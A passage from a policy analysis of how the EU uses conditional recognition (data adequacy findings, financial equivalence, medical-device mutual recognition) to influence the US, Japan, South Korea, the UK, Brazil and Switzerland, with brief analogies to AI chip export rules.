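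Latombe mainly argued that the review court could not be independent of the executive that had created it. According to *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025), the General Court answered that a foreign country must have equivalent safeguards but may use different institutions to provide them. The Attorney General could dismiss the judges only for good reason and had to consult a watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, before appointing them. Latombe also argued that the agencies should need approval before collecting data in bulk, but the General Court held that review afterwards was enough. Finally, he complained that American law has no general ban on purely automated decisions about people. The General Court thought this gap was small, because the GDPR still applies to many of the companies and American laws on matters such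 as credit and employment cover most of the rest.

The most questionable part of the judgment is that the General Court considered the facts only as they stood in July 2023. Early in 2025, President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the oversight board, which left it without a quorum. The General Court relied on the board's role but did not take the dismissals into account. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, contrasts this with the CJEU's approach, under which later events matter. Nash attributes this to procedure, because in a direct action for annulment the General Court can review only whether the finding was lawful when the Commission adopted it. If that is right, the judgment does little to settle whether American protection was still adequate in 2025. Fahey (2025), in *The Challenge to EU-US Data flows Before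 The General Court in Latombe*, calls the review light-touch and suggests that its historical focus may prove fatal.

According to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*, the General Court also observed that the Commission could amend or repeal the finding if American safeguards weakened. This is legally correct, but it leaves the decision to the institution that negotiated the arrangement and has the most reason to keep it.

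Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. In *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), he challenges the General Court's conclusions on the review court's independence, its creation without a statute and bulk collection without prior approval. He also objects that the president can secretly add to the purposes for which the agencies may collect data in bulk. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* notes that the CJEU has been more sceptical of American surveillance than the General Court. The CJEU had not ruled by 19 November 2026, when Duball (2026) reported on the case in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*.

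### Trump v. Slaughter

By then a US Supreme Court ruling had also cast doubt on the finding. On 29 June 2026 the court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will. Congress had allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the court had upheld that protection in 1935. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power and must therefore answer to the president. The ruling affects the finding because the framework relies on the FTC for independent oversight of the companies that join, as WSGR Data Advisor's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026) explains.

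The privacy organization noyb, which Schrems chairs, responded the same day with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). The EU's treaties require an independent authority to supervise data protection, so noyb argues that a country with essentially equivalent protection must have one too. The Commission chose the FTC for this role and referred to it 259 times in the finding. Since the FTC can no longer be independent, noyb concludes that the finding has lost its basis.

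Congress could not easily repair it either, because a new agency would presumably have the same defect. Schrems wrote in noyb's letter to the Commission, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), that the conflict would last until the EU countries unanimously changed their treaties or the United States changed or reinterpreted its constitution. He asked the Commission to repeal the finding with a transition period, so that companies would not suddenly lose their legal basis for transfers, as they had in 2015 and 2020.

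The step from the EU's own treaties to the foreign country is the most contestable part of this argument. Under the GDPR the Commission must "take account of" whether an independent regulator exists, but this is one factor among several, and essential equivalence allows the foreign country's institutions to differ from the EU's. The Commission could argue that American courts, private arbitration and the FTC together protect people well enough. But the GDPR's preamble calls for effective independent supervision in the foreign country, and in Schrems I the judges described independent regulators as an essential component of data protection within the EU, so they would find it difficult to treat independence as optional in the United States.

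The EDPB was more cautious than noyb. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, its chair, Talus (2026), reminded the Commission on 31 July that the finding expressly mentions the commissioners' protection from dismissal, and asked it to assess closely whether the ruling affected the framework. In *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) thought the ruling could make European courts more likely to overturn the finding. BBB National Programs was more hopeful in *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken*, arguing that a fresh assessment could support the framework with stronger evidence. The organization sells dispute-resolution services to companies in the framework, so it has an interest in the framework's survival, but its point is reasonable if the Commission is prepared to reach an unwelcome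 conclusion.

A separate dispute concerns whether the Data Protection Review Court can be independent. Schrems argues that if Congress cannot create an independent body within the executive, a president cannot create one by an order that any president can revoke. Christakis and colleagues disagree, because they think the Supreme Court restricted Congress and left the executive free to limit itself. The Supreme Court also declined to decide whether specialized judges outside the ordinary federal courts can be protected from dismissal, and it preserved earlier rulings that allow such protection for lower-ranking officials.

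This is a good answer to the claim that the review court has become unlawful, but it does not show that the court is secure. To repeal the regulation, the Attorney General would have to follow a public procedure and give reasons, but the president can revoke the executive order behind it at any time.

American and European officials responded in November 2026 at a conference of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Commerce Department, saw no practical impact from the ruling. He said the FTC still had the power and the duty to enforce companies' promises, and that a complaint would reach the FTC only after the company, an independent dispute body and binding arbitration had all failed to resolve it. Louisa Klingvall, acting head of the Commission unit responsible for data flows, largely shared his confidence, though she said the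 Commission's assessment was continuing. She stressed that the ruling mainly concerned companies' handling of data, not government surveillance, and did not affect standard contractual clauses.

Greenstein's reply does not address the main worry, which is that the commissioners might now lose their jobs for pursuing a technology company the president wanted to protect. Rules on independence exist to prevent that. Klingvall's point about the clauses is stronger. EU regulators supervise the companies that send data under the clauses, so a judgment against the finding because of the FTC would leave those transfers lawful.

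*Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026) reports that Schrems had announced a lawsuit by early July, but he had not filed it by 19 November. The finding therefore remains in force, and the planned lawsuit has not deterred companies. Allioui counted more than 2,800 certified companies in October 2025, and the Commerce Department counted more than 3,700 participants in November 2026.

### Who enforced the standard

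The Commission knew about Safe Harbor's failings almost two years before the CJEU struck the scheme down. In November 2013 it reported that a significant number of companies were not fully complying with the principles, and that every company in PRISM, a large NSA collection programme, appeared to be certified under Safe Harbor. It concluded that the scheme could not continue as it was, but that revoking it would harm the companies that used it. So it opened talks with the American authorities and left its adequacy finding in place.

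The Commission had understandable reasons to hesitate. A refusal would have brought immediate complaints from companies on both sides of the Atlantic and a quarrel with an ally, while people whose data an intelligence agency collects may never know they have something to complain about. The political pressure has continued. Fahey notes that the EU and the United States reached a trade agreement in August 2025, and that this was followed by threats of American sanctions against Commission officials over a different digital law. The Commission has withdrawn recognition from Switzerland in another field to gain leverage, but it has never withdrawn a data finding for the United States.

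Private litigants did not have to weigh these costs, and the CJEU's judges do not negotiate trade agreements. This made them better at enforcing the standard, but they were slow. Safe Harbor lasted fifteen years and Privacy Shield four, so companies sent data to the United States for a total of nineteen years under findings that the court later ruled invalid, and the judges could not bring that data back.

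The check also depended on features of European data law that may be missing elsewhere. Schrems had a fundamental right to data protection, a regulator to complain to and a route from an Irish court to the CJEU. If a government approved the export of AI chips to a country with weak safety rules, it is not obvious who could show that the decision violated their rights.

The judges probably strengthened the Commission's negotiating position, since it could truthfully tell American officials that a weak agreement would not survive. After each defeat the United States offered more, first an Ombudsperson in 2016 and then a tribunal with binding powers in 2022. The second offer may have been stronger because American companies stood to lose more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that free transfers are worth 100 to the United States and transfers under standard clauses are worth 85. An adequacy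 finding then adds only 15, which would not justify surveillance reforms whose drawbacks the government puts at 30. If the judges' reasoning also puts the clauses in doubt, so that they are worth only 40, a finding adds 60, and the government should accept the reforms if it thinks they have a better than even chance of satisfying the CJEU.

*Schrems II* put the standard contractual clauses in doubt, which helped bring about larger US concessions, though the Biden administration was also unusually willing to accommodate EU law. *Trump v. Slaughter* will probably put less pressure on Washington, because companies could keep using the clauses without the FTC.

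### Did American surveillance law change?

Some of the changes since 2000 are substantial. The Safe Harbor principles placed no limits on the American government, whereas Executive Order 14086 restricts its intelligence agencies and gives Europeans a tribunal that can issue binding decisions. These protections apply to European data whatever legal basis a company uses to transfer it, including data sent to companies outside the framework. The General Court accepted that they were essentially equivalent to those in the EU.

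The order has also survived a change of president. President Trump revoked more than 80 executive orders on the first day of his second term, but this one was still in force in July 2026. Nash thinks revocation is unlikely unless a president wants to give up the adequacy finding, because losing it would hurt American businesses. The United States is a party to Latombe's appeal, which also suggests that its government values the finding. Conditional access may therefore have helped to preserve a reform that a new president could have revoked on his own.

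But the reforms did not change the underlying law. An executive order cannot amend section 702, and the agencies may still collect data in bulk. The 2023 arrangement did replace an Ombudsperson who could only look into complaints with a tribunal that can bind the agencies, a difference noyb understates when it describes the arrangement as largely a copy of its predecessors. noyb's objection that the protections depend on the president is harder to answer, and the oversight board's loss of its quorum supports it. The board could no longer properly review the new complaints system, even though the executive order and the regulation had not changed.

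There is much less evidence about what the agencies do in practice. The General Court considered only the situation in July 2023, so it did not examine how the agencies had applied the executive order since then or how the review court handled complaints. Nash expects a future case to raise both questions, most likely through a complaint to a national regulator, the route Schrems took in 2013.

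## EU data findings for Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Brazil

The American arrangements cover only companies that volunteer. Most other countries that want an EU adequacy finding must offer protection in their general law, so they are a better test of whether the prospect of a finding can lead a country to change its laws.

Rijo's *Explaining data adequacy* (2026) gives the European Commission's list of adequacy findings as of September 2026. It covers sixteen countries and territories and one international body, the European Patent Organisation. Seven of the sixteen are in Europe (the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Andorra, Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and the Faroe Islands), five are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay), and the other four are Japan, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand. Eleven of the sixteen have findings that predate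 the GDPR. The other five (Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, the United States and Brazil) received theirs under that law, which began to apply in May 2018.

### Japan's rules for European data

Japan reformed its privacy law in 2017 to give people enforceable rights and create an independent regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC). Some differences from EU law remained, so in June 2018 the PPC adopted Supplementary Rules, which bind Japanese companies but cover only personal data from the EU. Japan and the EU concluded their talks a month later, according to HSF Kramer's *Japan adequacy decision adopted by the EU Commission* (2019), and in January 2019 each recognised the other's data protection.

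An annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/419* (2019) sets out the extra rules that Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) adopted for European data. Japanese law already gave special protection to information such as a person's race, medical history or criminal record. The PPC added sex life, sexual orientation and trade-union membership. It also let people see and correct records that a company planned to delete within six months, which Japanese law had excluded from that right. If a Tokyo hotel deleted its bookings after three months, a guest whose details came from a French travel agency could now ask to see them, but a guest who had booked in Japan still could not.

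The Japanese parliament removed this difference in a 2020 amendment, which took full effect in April 2022. The amendment abolished the six-month exception for everyone and required companies to tell all their customers more before asking for consent to send data abroad. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023) credits the adequacy finding with contributing to this convergence. The Commission was judging its own policy, and some reform would probably have happened anyway, because the amendment came out of a regular three-yearly review of the law. But parliament gave everyone the protections that the PPC had written for Europeans, which is hard to explain as coincidence. Companies' habits may also have helped. The PPC's interviews showed that some companies kept European data separate, while others applied the stricter rules to all their data and so would lose little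 from a general law.

There is less evidence that companies obeyed the rules. By the time of the EU's review, the PPC had received no complaints about the Supplementary Rules and had opened no investigations of its own. But people rarely know how a foreign company handles their data, and the web page for the PPC's helpline described it as "Japanese only". Between April 2019 and September 2020, the PPC demanded reports or documents in 459 cases under the privacy law as a whole but carried out only six on-site inspections. The European Commission urged the PPC to make random checks.

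The 2019 finding left out academic research and the public sector. The two sides had concluded talks on research by September 2025, according to the European Commission's *Joint press statement by Commissioner Michael McGrath and TEZUKA Satoru* (2025), but were still negotiating over the public sector.

### South Korea's regulator

South Korea was already negotiating in February 2019 (Ropes & Gray, *EU and Japan reciprocal adequacy decisions create the world's largest area*, 2019) and received its adequacy finding in December 2021. A 2020 reform made its Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) more independent and strengthened its enforcement powers. The reform went further than Japan's Supplementary Rules because it also protected people whose data had never been in Europe.

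South Korea also adopted supplementary rules, including one that required companies to notify people when they obtained European data about them from someone else. As in Japan, some of these rules later became general law. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), amendments to the privacy law now cover several of them, including a limit on sending data to other countries, and the PIPC will revoke the supplementary versions. A 2023 amendment also gave people a right to move their data between services and safeguards against automated decisions. These went beyond the supplementary rules, so South Korea's wish to keep the EU finding can't fully explain them.

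The PIPC has been a more forceful regulator than the PPC. It fined Google and Meta for illegally collecting data and investigated transfers abroad by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and AliExpress. Even so, in July 2026 the Commission asked the PIPC to make random checks of compliance with the supplementary rules, as it had asked the PPC three years earlier. Both requests suggest that the Commission knows much more about what these countries' laws require than about what companies do with European data.

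South Korea also copied the adequacy procedure itself. The 2023 amendment introduced an "equivalency recognition", which the European Commission's *Joint Press Statement by Haksoo Ko* (2024) compares to an EU adequacy finding. In September 2025 the EU became the first jurisdiction to receive one.

### Onward transfer

An adequacy finding would protect little if a company could send European data to Japan and then pass it to a country with weak rules. Restrictions on onward transfer prevent this by attaching conditions to the data after it arrives. Apart from a few exceptions in Japanese law, a Japanese company can pass European data to a company in another country only if:

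- the PPC has recognised that country's protection as equivalent to Japan's;
- a contract or other binding arrangement guarantees equivalent protection; or
- the person consents after learning about the circumstances of the transfer.

By the 2023 review, the PPC had recognised only the EU and the United Kingdom, and companies mostly used contracts.

The conditions also prevent companies from using the weakest arrangement that Japan accepts to move European data elsewhere. Japan participates in the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a certification scheme run by the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC. Japanese law allows companies to rely on such schemes for ordinary data but not for data from the EU, because certification does not bind the sender and the recipient to each other and guarantees less protection. The PPC's guidelines on international transfers did not mention this exclusion, so some companies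 may not have known about it. In 2026 the Commission asked South Korea to make clear that it did not accept the scheme either.

People in another country can also access data without anyone sending them a file. Line, which runs a popular Japanese messaging app, let a Chinese software company access personal data, including chat messages. The PPC found no specific violation, because new disclosure rules were not yet in force, but Line later named the countries concerned in its privacy policy. A safety condition on chip exports would face the same problem, because foreign companies could rent chips and use them remotely without the chips being exported.

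### The United Kingdom's expiry date

The United Kingdom had applied the GDPR as an EU member, so the European Commission was mainly concerned that British law might diverge later. According to Ropes & Gray, the Commission refused to open talks until after Brexit. It adopted two findings in June 2021. One covers general data, though it originally left out data sent for immigration control. The other covers law enforcement, which the Commission has not included in any other country's finding. Both were due to expire on 27 June 2025.

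Shortly before that date, Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which among other things relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions. The Commission needed time to assess the changes, so on 24 June it extended both findings by six months. On 19 December it renewed them until December 2031. Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, said in a statement that British safeguards remained "closely aligned with EU standards", even after the recent legislation (European Commission, 2025).

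An ordinary finding remains in force until the Commission or the CJEU ends it, and the Commission left Safe Harbor in place for almost two years after documenting its failings. A finding with an expiry date lapses unless the Commission renews it, so the Commission has to review the country's law again. But the Commission can postpone the deadline, as it did here, and companies on both sides will usually want it to. An expiry date also makes it harder for companies to plan. A British company that signed a five-year contract in 2024 to process European data could not be sure that the finding would last even half that time.

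The renewal doesn't show how much the deadline restrained Parliament. Without the deadline, British ministers might have proposed a looser law, or they might have kept close to the GDPR anyway because many British companies must follow it when they serve customers in the EU.

### Brazil and Kenya

Brazil adopted its general data protection law in 2018, the year the GDPR began to apply. Rijo reports that on 5 September 2025 the Commission asked European data regulators for their opinion on its draft finding, and that it received 145 pages two months later. The Commission adopted the finding on 26 January 2026, and Brazil recognised the EU's protection the next day, according to JD Supra's *Mutual adequacy between the EU and Brazil*.

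The final stage of Brazil's finding took less than five months, but the country's law was already more than seven years old. Brazilian legislators may have hoped for a finding in 2018, but the long gap makes their law weaker evidence that the prospect of a finding influences foreign law than the Japanese and Korean rules, which officials wrote specifically to obtain one. Like the Japanese and Korean findings, Brazil's does not cover exchanges between law-enforcement authorities.

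Kenya may be the next country to receive a finding. It concluded two years of technical talks with the Commission in November 2026, but neither side had yet adopted one. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026) predicts that the main benefits will go to businesses that handle European customers' data, such as outsourcing companies.

### Why other countries copied EU law

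Far more countries have adopted data protection laws than have received EU findings. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 162 countries with such laws in 2023, more than twice as many as a dozen years earlier, according to Swift's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* (2023). About 130 of those countries are outside the thirty European countries where the GDPR applies.

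Privacy Laws & Business' *EU adequacy decisions lead "the Brussels effect"* estimates that more than a hundred further countries have laws that the Commission could consider. The Commission has approved five countries in the eight and a half years since the GDPR began to apply, and at that rate another hundred would take 170 years. A country with valuable trade can expect to be considered sooner, but most of the others had very little chance of soon securing a finding by complying.

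The standard has also been hard to predict. *EU adequacy assessments*, a study of successful and failed bids, found that the criteria have become stricter, but that the Commission used to take trade into account and approved some countries that fell short of EU standards. Saluste (2021) compared Australia, which the EU turned down, with New Zealand and Japan, which it accepted, and criticised the lack of transparency. Commission officials later told her in interviews that if a country's domestic law was not enough by itself, they could combine it with other legal tools, such as standard contractual clauses. Only countries that had entered talks knew of this option. Schwartz (2019), who studied the Japanese and American cases, concluded that the adequacy requirement gave the EU significant leverage, but that the EU applied it flexibly.

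Imitation probably explains much of the wider spread. McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, compared the texts of data laws from around the world, using a dataset of 148. One of their measures, the Jaccard distance, is

1 − (text fragments found in both laws ÷ text fragments found in either law)

If two laws contain 100 different fragments between them and share 25, their distance is 0.75. Identical laws score 0, and laws with nothing in common score 1. The average distance between two data laws was 0.752. India's Companies Act of 1956, a known copy of a British law, scored 0.541 against the original, while the first American copyright law scored 0.768 against the English statute that influenced it. The typical pair of data laws therefore resembles influence more than copying.

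McNicholas and Crum also found that the four most similar pairs of data laws were on average only 3.5 years apart, compared with more than eight years for gaming compacts, which regulate gambling. This left legislators little time to see how the earlier law worked, so McNicholas and Crum conclude that many of them were imitating other countries rather than learning from their results. But the short gap does not rule out adequacy as a motive, because governments competing for the same reward would also legislate in quick succession.

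McNicholas and Crum found that laws resembled those of nearby countries more than they continued to converge on the EU's text. For instance, Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda both list the administration of justice as a reason for processing data, while Zambia and Zimbabwe do not. This regional pattern is harder to explain by adequacy alone, because a government that wanted only to satisfy the Commission would have had more reason to copy the EU directly.

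EU-style privacy laws were already common before the GDPR. *The European model*, from the French data regulator CNIL, cites Greenleaf's finding that 32 of 39 non-European regimes closely resembled the EU's 1995 directive. It is unclear from this whether those countries were simply imitating the EU or seeking an adequacy finding, since the directive also restricted data transfers to countries without adequate protection. The influence of adequacy findings is easier to see in countries that already have one and fear losing it. Canadian lawmakers considered updating their privacy law partly because of this fear, according to MLex's *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it*.

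### The Brussels effect

EU rules can also spread without any foreign government changing its law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. A company that must follow EU rules to sell in Europe will follow them elsewhere too if

N < D

where N is the extra cost of applying the rules in its other markets and D is the cost of developing and maintaining a separate product for them. If N is 10 million euros a year and D is 15 million, the company will sell one product everywhere. If a separate version costs only 5 million, customers outside Europe will get the less protective one.

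The evidence from privacy is mixed. Facebook pledged in 2018 to apply the GDPR's standards to its global operations, though perhaps not to all of them or at once, according to the journal article *The European General Data Protection Regulation*. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018) found that website privacy policies had become a third longer in its EU sample and a fifth longer in its global one. The EU policies also improved more in substance and complied more often. The GDPR therefore had a weaker effect outside Europe, and a better privacy policy does not prove that a company handles data better.

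In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written when the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that parts of the Act would have a similar effect. They expected this mainly for products the EU classed as high-risk, which they put at 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. Medical devices and some systems for managing workers were likely candidates, while credit-scoring systems were less likely because their markets are more regional. They also thought the effect depended on how early in development a company would have to create a separate version for the EU. A company can switch a warning label off in one country quite cheaply, but a rule about training might require it to train a second model.

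Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to copy parts of the Act as well. Some might think it a good model, while others might not want companies that already followed it to face a second set of rules. The EU could also reward imitation through trade rules, as it does with adequacy findings.

The part of the forecast about high-risk products has not yet had a fair test. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so companies don't yet have to build the compliant products that were supposed to spread. Governments that want to see results before copying the Act will also have to wait, though the history of data laws suggests that many will copy it without waiting. Huq (2025) is more pessimistic about digital rules in general and expects the conflict between the United States and China to limit global agreement to the less important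 questions.

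## Switzerland and the withdrawal of EU recognition

On 30 June 2019 the EU's recognition of Switzerland's stock exchanges expired, although the European Commission had twice found their rules equivalent to the EU's. Recognition of new Swiss medical devices lapsed two years later. Both times the Commission was waiting for progress on a much broader treaty with Switzerland. It is often hard to prove that diplomatic aims overrode a technical assessment, because officials can give a technical reason for a political decision, but here the Commission put the political condition in writing.

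### Equivalence in EU financial law

About forty provisions of EU financial law allow the European Commission to declare a foreign country's rules and supervision equivalent to the EU's. By July 2019 it had made more than 280 such decisions for over thirty countries, according to the Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019). Each decision covers a particular area, such as credit ratings or share trading, so a country's rules can be equivalent in one area but not another. As with data protection, foreign rules can differ from the EU's but must achieve the same results.

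The Commission describes these decisions as unilateral and discretionary. A country has no right to recognition, or even to an assessment, even if it clearly meets the criteria. The Commission can set a time limit, recognise only part of a country's system, or withdraw recognition with or without a transition period. It considers EU policy on sanctions, money laundering and tax, as well as "other relevant external policy priorities", which could cover almost any diplomatic dispute.

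Some of this flexibility is sensible. Financial rules change often, and an outdated finding could expose European investors to risks that nobody has checked. A time limit also lets the Commission see how well foreign supervisors cooperate before it commits for longer.

In July 2019, for example, the Commission withdrew its recognition of credit-rating rules in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore. The EU had tightened its own rules in 2013, and these countries decided that too little business was at stake to justify changing theirs. The Commission told them in advance and gave them a chance to respond. Unlike Switzerland, they lost recognition because their rules no longer met the EU's standard.

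### The stock exchanges

From January 2018, a new EU rule required European investment firms to trade shares that were regularly traded in the EU on an EU venue or one in a country that the Commission had recognised. This mattered a great deal to Switzerland because every share in its top-20 index also traded in the EU, but most of the trading took place on the Swiss exchanges.

EU law set four conditions for recognition. The foreign authorities had to license and supervise their exchanges effectively. The exchanges needed clear rules for admitting shares, listed companies had to publish regular information, and the country's law had to prevent insider dealing and market manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017) examined Swiss law point by point and concluded that it met all four conditions. But the decision limited recognition to one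 year and said that any extension would depend in particular on progress towards the treaty.

Bruegel's *The consequences of Switzerland’s lost equivalence status* (2019) explains that the treaty was meant to provide a common framework for interpreting and updating the roughly 120 separate agreements that govern relations between Switzerland and the EU. The two sides had been negotiating it since 2014. The Swiss government's main concerns were state subsidies, the protection of Swiss wages and the free movement of EU citizens, which have little to do with how a stock exchange prevents insider dealing.

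The political condition seems to have been added late. *Last-Minute Christmas Gift With a Catch*, by the Swiss think tank foraus, reports that a draft leaked in November 2017 contained neither a time limit nor a link to the treaty. It adds that no earlier equivalence decision had explicitly referred to political issues.

By December 2018 the negotiators had agreed on a full draft of the treaty, and the Swiss government had decided to consult on it at home until the following spring. The European Commission extended recognition by six months in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018). It again found that Switzerland met all four conditions and again cited progress on the treaty as a reason for the expiry date. When the Swiss government asked for further assurances in June 2019, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, offered to clarify the text but refused to renegotiate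 it. The Commission then let recognition expire.

### How Switzerland switched off the EU rule

The Swiss government had prepared for this. The EU rule covered only shares that traded in the EU, so Switzerland could stop the rule from applying by ending that trade. An ordinance of November 2018 required foreign venues to obtain Swiss recognition before they could trade Swiss companies' shares. Switzerland activated this measure against the EU from 1 July 2019 (Swiss Federal Department of Finance, *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure*, 2019).

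If the EU had withdrawn recognition and Switzerland had done nothing, a broker in Paris who wanted shares in a Swiss insurer would have had to buy them on an EU venue. Because the Swiss ban stopped the shares from trading on EU venues, the EU rule did not apply and the broker could still buy them in Zurich. Bruegel notes an exception for shares formally listed in both Switzerland and the EU, which could continue to trade in both.

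### Who paid for the stock-exchange dispute

The main Swiss exchange, SIX, gained business. Mason (2019) reported in *EU row with Bern*, a Reuters article, that its share of trading in Zurich-listed shares rose from 70 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Its turnover rose 38 per cent year on year in July and 51 per cent in August. If total trading had stayed the same, a move from 70 to 100 per cent would have raised turnover by about 43 per cent, so SIX seems mostly to have taken over trading from EU venues. Its chief executive, Jos Dijsselhof, said the EU's pressure had not worked: "We now have all the volume." He also thought the loss of competition would harm the market in the long run.

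Investors were already paying for that loss. They buy at a slightly higher price than they can sell at, and this gap, the spread, is a cost of trading that competition between venues can narrow. Markets Media's *Plato Publishes Research on Fragmentation & Market Quality* (2025) summarises a study by Michał Dzieliński, Björn Hagströmer and Chengcheng Qu, who used German shares as a comparison group and also measured market depth, the quantity of shares on offer in the order book.

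| Shares | Change in spread | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss shares for which venues had competed most on price and depth | +23% | −33% |
| Other Swiss shares | +5% | −17% |
| German shares | About the same as other Swiss shares | −7% |

After allowing for the change in Germany, the spread on the most affected Swiss shares rose by about 18 percentage points. The results were similar on the Swiss exchange alone, so even investors who had always traded there faced higher costs. Private Banker International's *Equivalence hits Swiss trading* reports that an earlier study of $36 billion of trades by Virtu Financial, a trading firm, found that shares in small and medium-sized companies had become a fifth more expensive to trade.

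SIX's president, Thomas Wellauer, was more positive, saying that liquidity had risen dramatically and that clients had benefited, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss stock exchange benefited from EU ban, says SIX president*. More orders reached SIX, but investors could no longer trade against the orders on the EU venues. The academic study is more convincing because it measured the whole market and allowed for changes that also affected German shares.

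Loyens & Loeff's *Look back* explains that Swiss companies also lost the ability to arrange dual listings in the EU, and that EU law did not let a bidder in a cross-border takeover pay with Swiss-listed shares unless it also offered cash. But the harm was spread across many investors and companies, while SIX gained a great deal, so the dispute put little pressure on the Swiss government to sign the treaty.

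The dispute faded, and European firms regained normal access to Swiss shares, without the Commission renewing its recognition. Britain, which had left the EU, recognised the Swiss rules in February 2021, and Swiss shares returned to British venues. In March 2024 the EU limited its trading rule to shares with identification codes from the European Economic Area, which excludes most Swiss shares. Switzerland removed the EU from its protection list on 1 May 2025, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list* (2025) had announced, but said it would keep seeking formal equivalence.

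### Medical devices

Switzerland had no similar way out when EU recognition of its medical devices lapsed. According to Swissmedic's *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021*, Switzerland had regulated devices as the EU did since 2001. Under a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepted the other's certificates, and Swiss manufacturers could sell in the EU on much the same terms as EU manufacturers.

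A stricter EU regulation took effect on 26 May 2021. Switzerland incorporated the new requirements into its own law, but the two sides also had to update their agreement to cover certificates under the new rules. The European Commission refused to update it without substantial progress on the treaty. The Commission offered only to keep existing Swiss certificates valid for a transitional period (*Message EU Switzerland MRA Information from the Commission*, 2021).

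On 26 May the Swiss government announced that it would not sign the treaty, citing wage protection and state aid among other reasons. Recognition under the new regulation lapsed the same day, according to Casus Consulting's *Switzerland is a third country for medical devices*. The government had abandoned the talks knowing what would happen to the device industry. Laboratory tests on blood and other samples lost recognition exactly a year later, when the EU's new rules for them took effect.

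Swiss manufacturers now had to appoint a representative in the EU and change their labels, according to Swiss Medtech's *Notice from the European Commission*. These costs fall most heavily on small companies. If a representative and new labels cost a hypothetical 200,000 francs a year, a company with EU sales of 100 million francs would spend 0.2 per cent of that revenue on them, while a company with EU sales of 2 million would spend 10 per cent. The smaller company might stop exporting some products.

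European patients also faced a risk, since a hospital that relies on a specialised Swiss implant may not find a substitute quickly. The Commission acknowledged this when it justified its offer on existing certificates partly as a way to prevent supply disruptions in the EU. But Switzerland could not use that risk as leverage, as it had used share trading. Banning exports of its own devices would have further harmed its manufacturers, and banning European devices would have harmed Swiss patients without restoring access to the EU.

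### The new agreements

The two sides later negotiated a new package of agreements, and in February 2026 the EU's governments took a decision on signing it. According to Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026), the package includes a protocol to amend the mutual recognition agreement, which could restore recognition for medical devices.

Swiss politics could still prevent this. In June 2026 voters rejected a proposal to cap the country's population at ten million, but Romy and Pisani cautioned that relations with the EU remained unsettled (*Swiss vote eases pressure, but EU agreements remain uncertain* (2026)). In September the upper house of parliament backed the package in principle by 29 votes to 15 (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026)). It also toughened the rules on referendums and immigration (Le News,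 *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026)). The European Parliament approved the package on 25 November with 584 votes in favour (Le News, *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland* (2026)).

If the package takes effect, the Commission may argue that its pressure worked. The stock-exchange dispute probably contributed little, because the EU had already exempted most Swiss shares from its rule in 2024. The loss of device recognition more plausibly contributed, since it gave manufacturers a continuing reason to want an agreement. But the package covers many other matters, and it came more than five years after the Commission first limited recognition of the exchanges.

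### The Commission's defence and the Swiss reply

The European Commission argued in *MiFID II* (2017) that Switzerland was a special case. It had just recognised exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong and Australia, but European firms traded Swiss shares far more widely, so any failure of Swiss supervision would do more damage in the EU. Switzerland also had much closer commercial ties with the EU, which the Commission thought needed a special framework. EU governments had already said they would grant no further market access without one, and the Swiss government had intended to conclude the treaty by the end of 2018.

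Doris Leuthard, then the Swiss president, replied that Switzerland met the conditions as fully as countries that had received indefinite recognition. She called the time limit "a clear case of discrimination" and objected to linking a technical question with an institutional one, as Business Recorder reported. Her government also doubted that the decision was legal, according to Swissinfo.

The Swiss had the better argument about the exchanges. Heavy trading in Swiss shares is a good reason to examine Swiss supervision closely, but the Commission did so twice and found it satisfactory, and a treaty on subsidies and migration would not have made the exchanges safer.

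The Commission had a stronger case on medical devices. The agreement gave Swiss manufacturers access to the EU market because Swiss rules kept pace with the EU's, and the proposed treaty would have governed how the two sides updated such agreements. Without the treaty, they would have had to renegotiate whenever EU law changed. But Switzerland had already adopted the new device rules, so the Commission could have updated the agreement and kept negotiating about future changes. It withheld the update mainly to gain leverage.

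### What override does to the incentive

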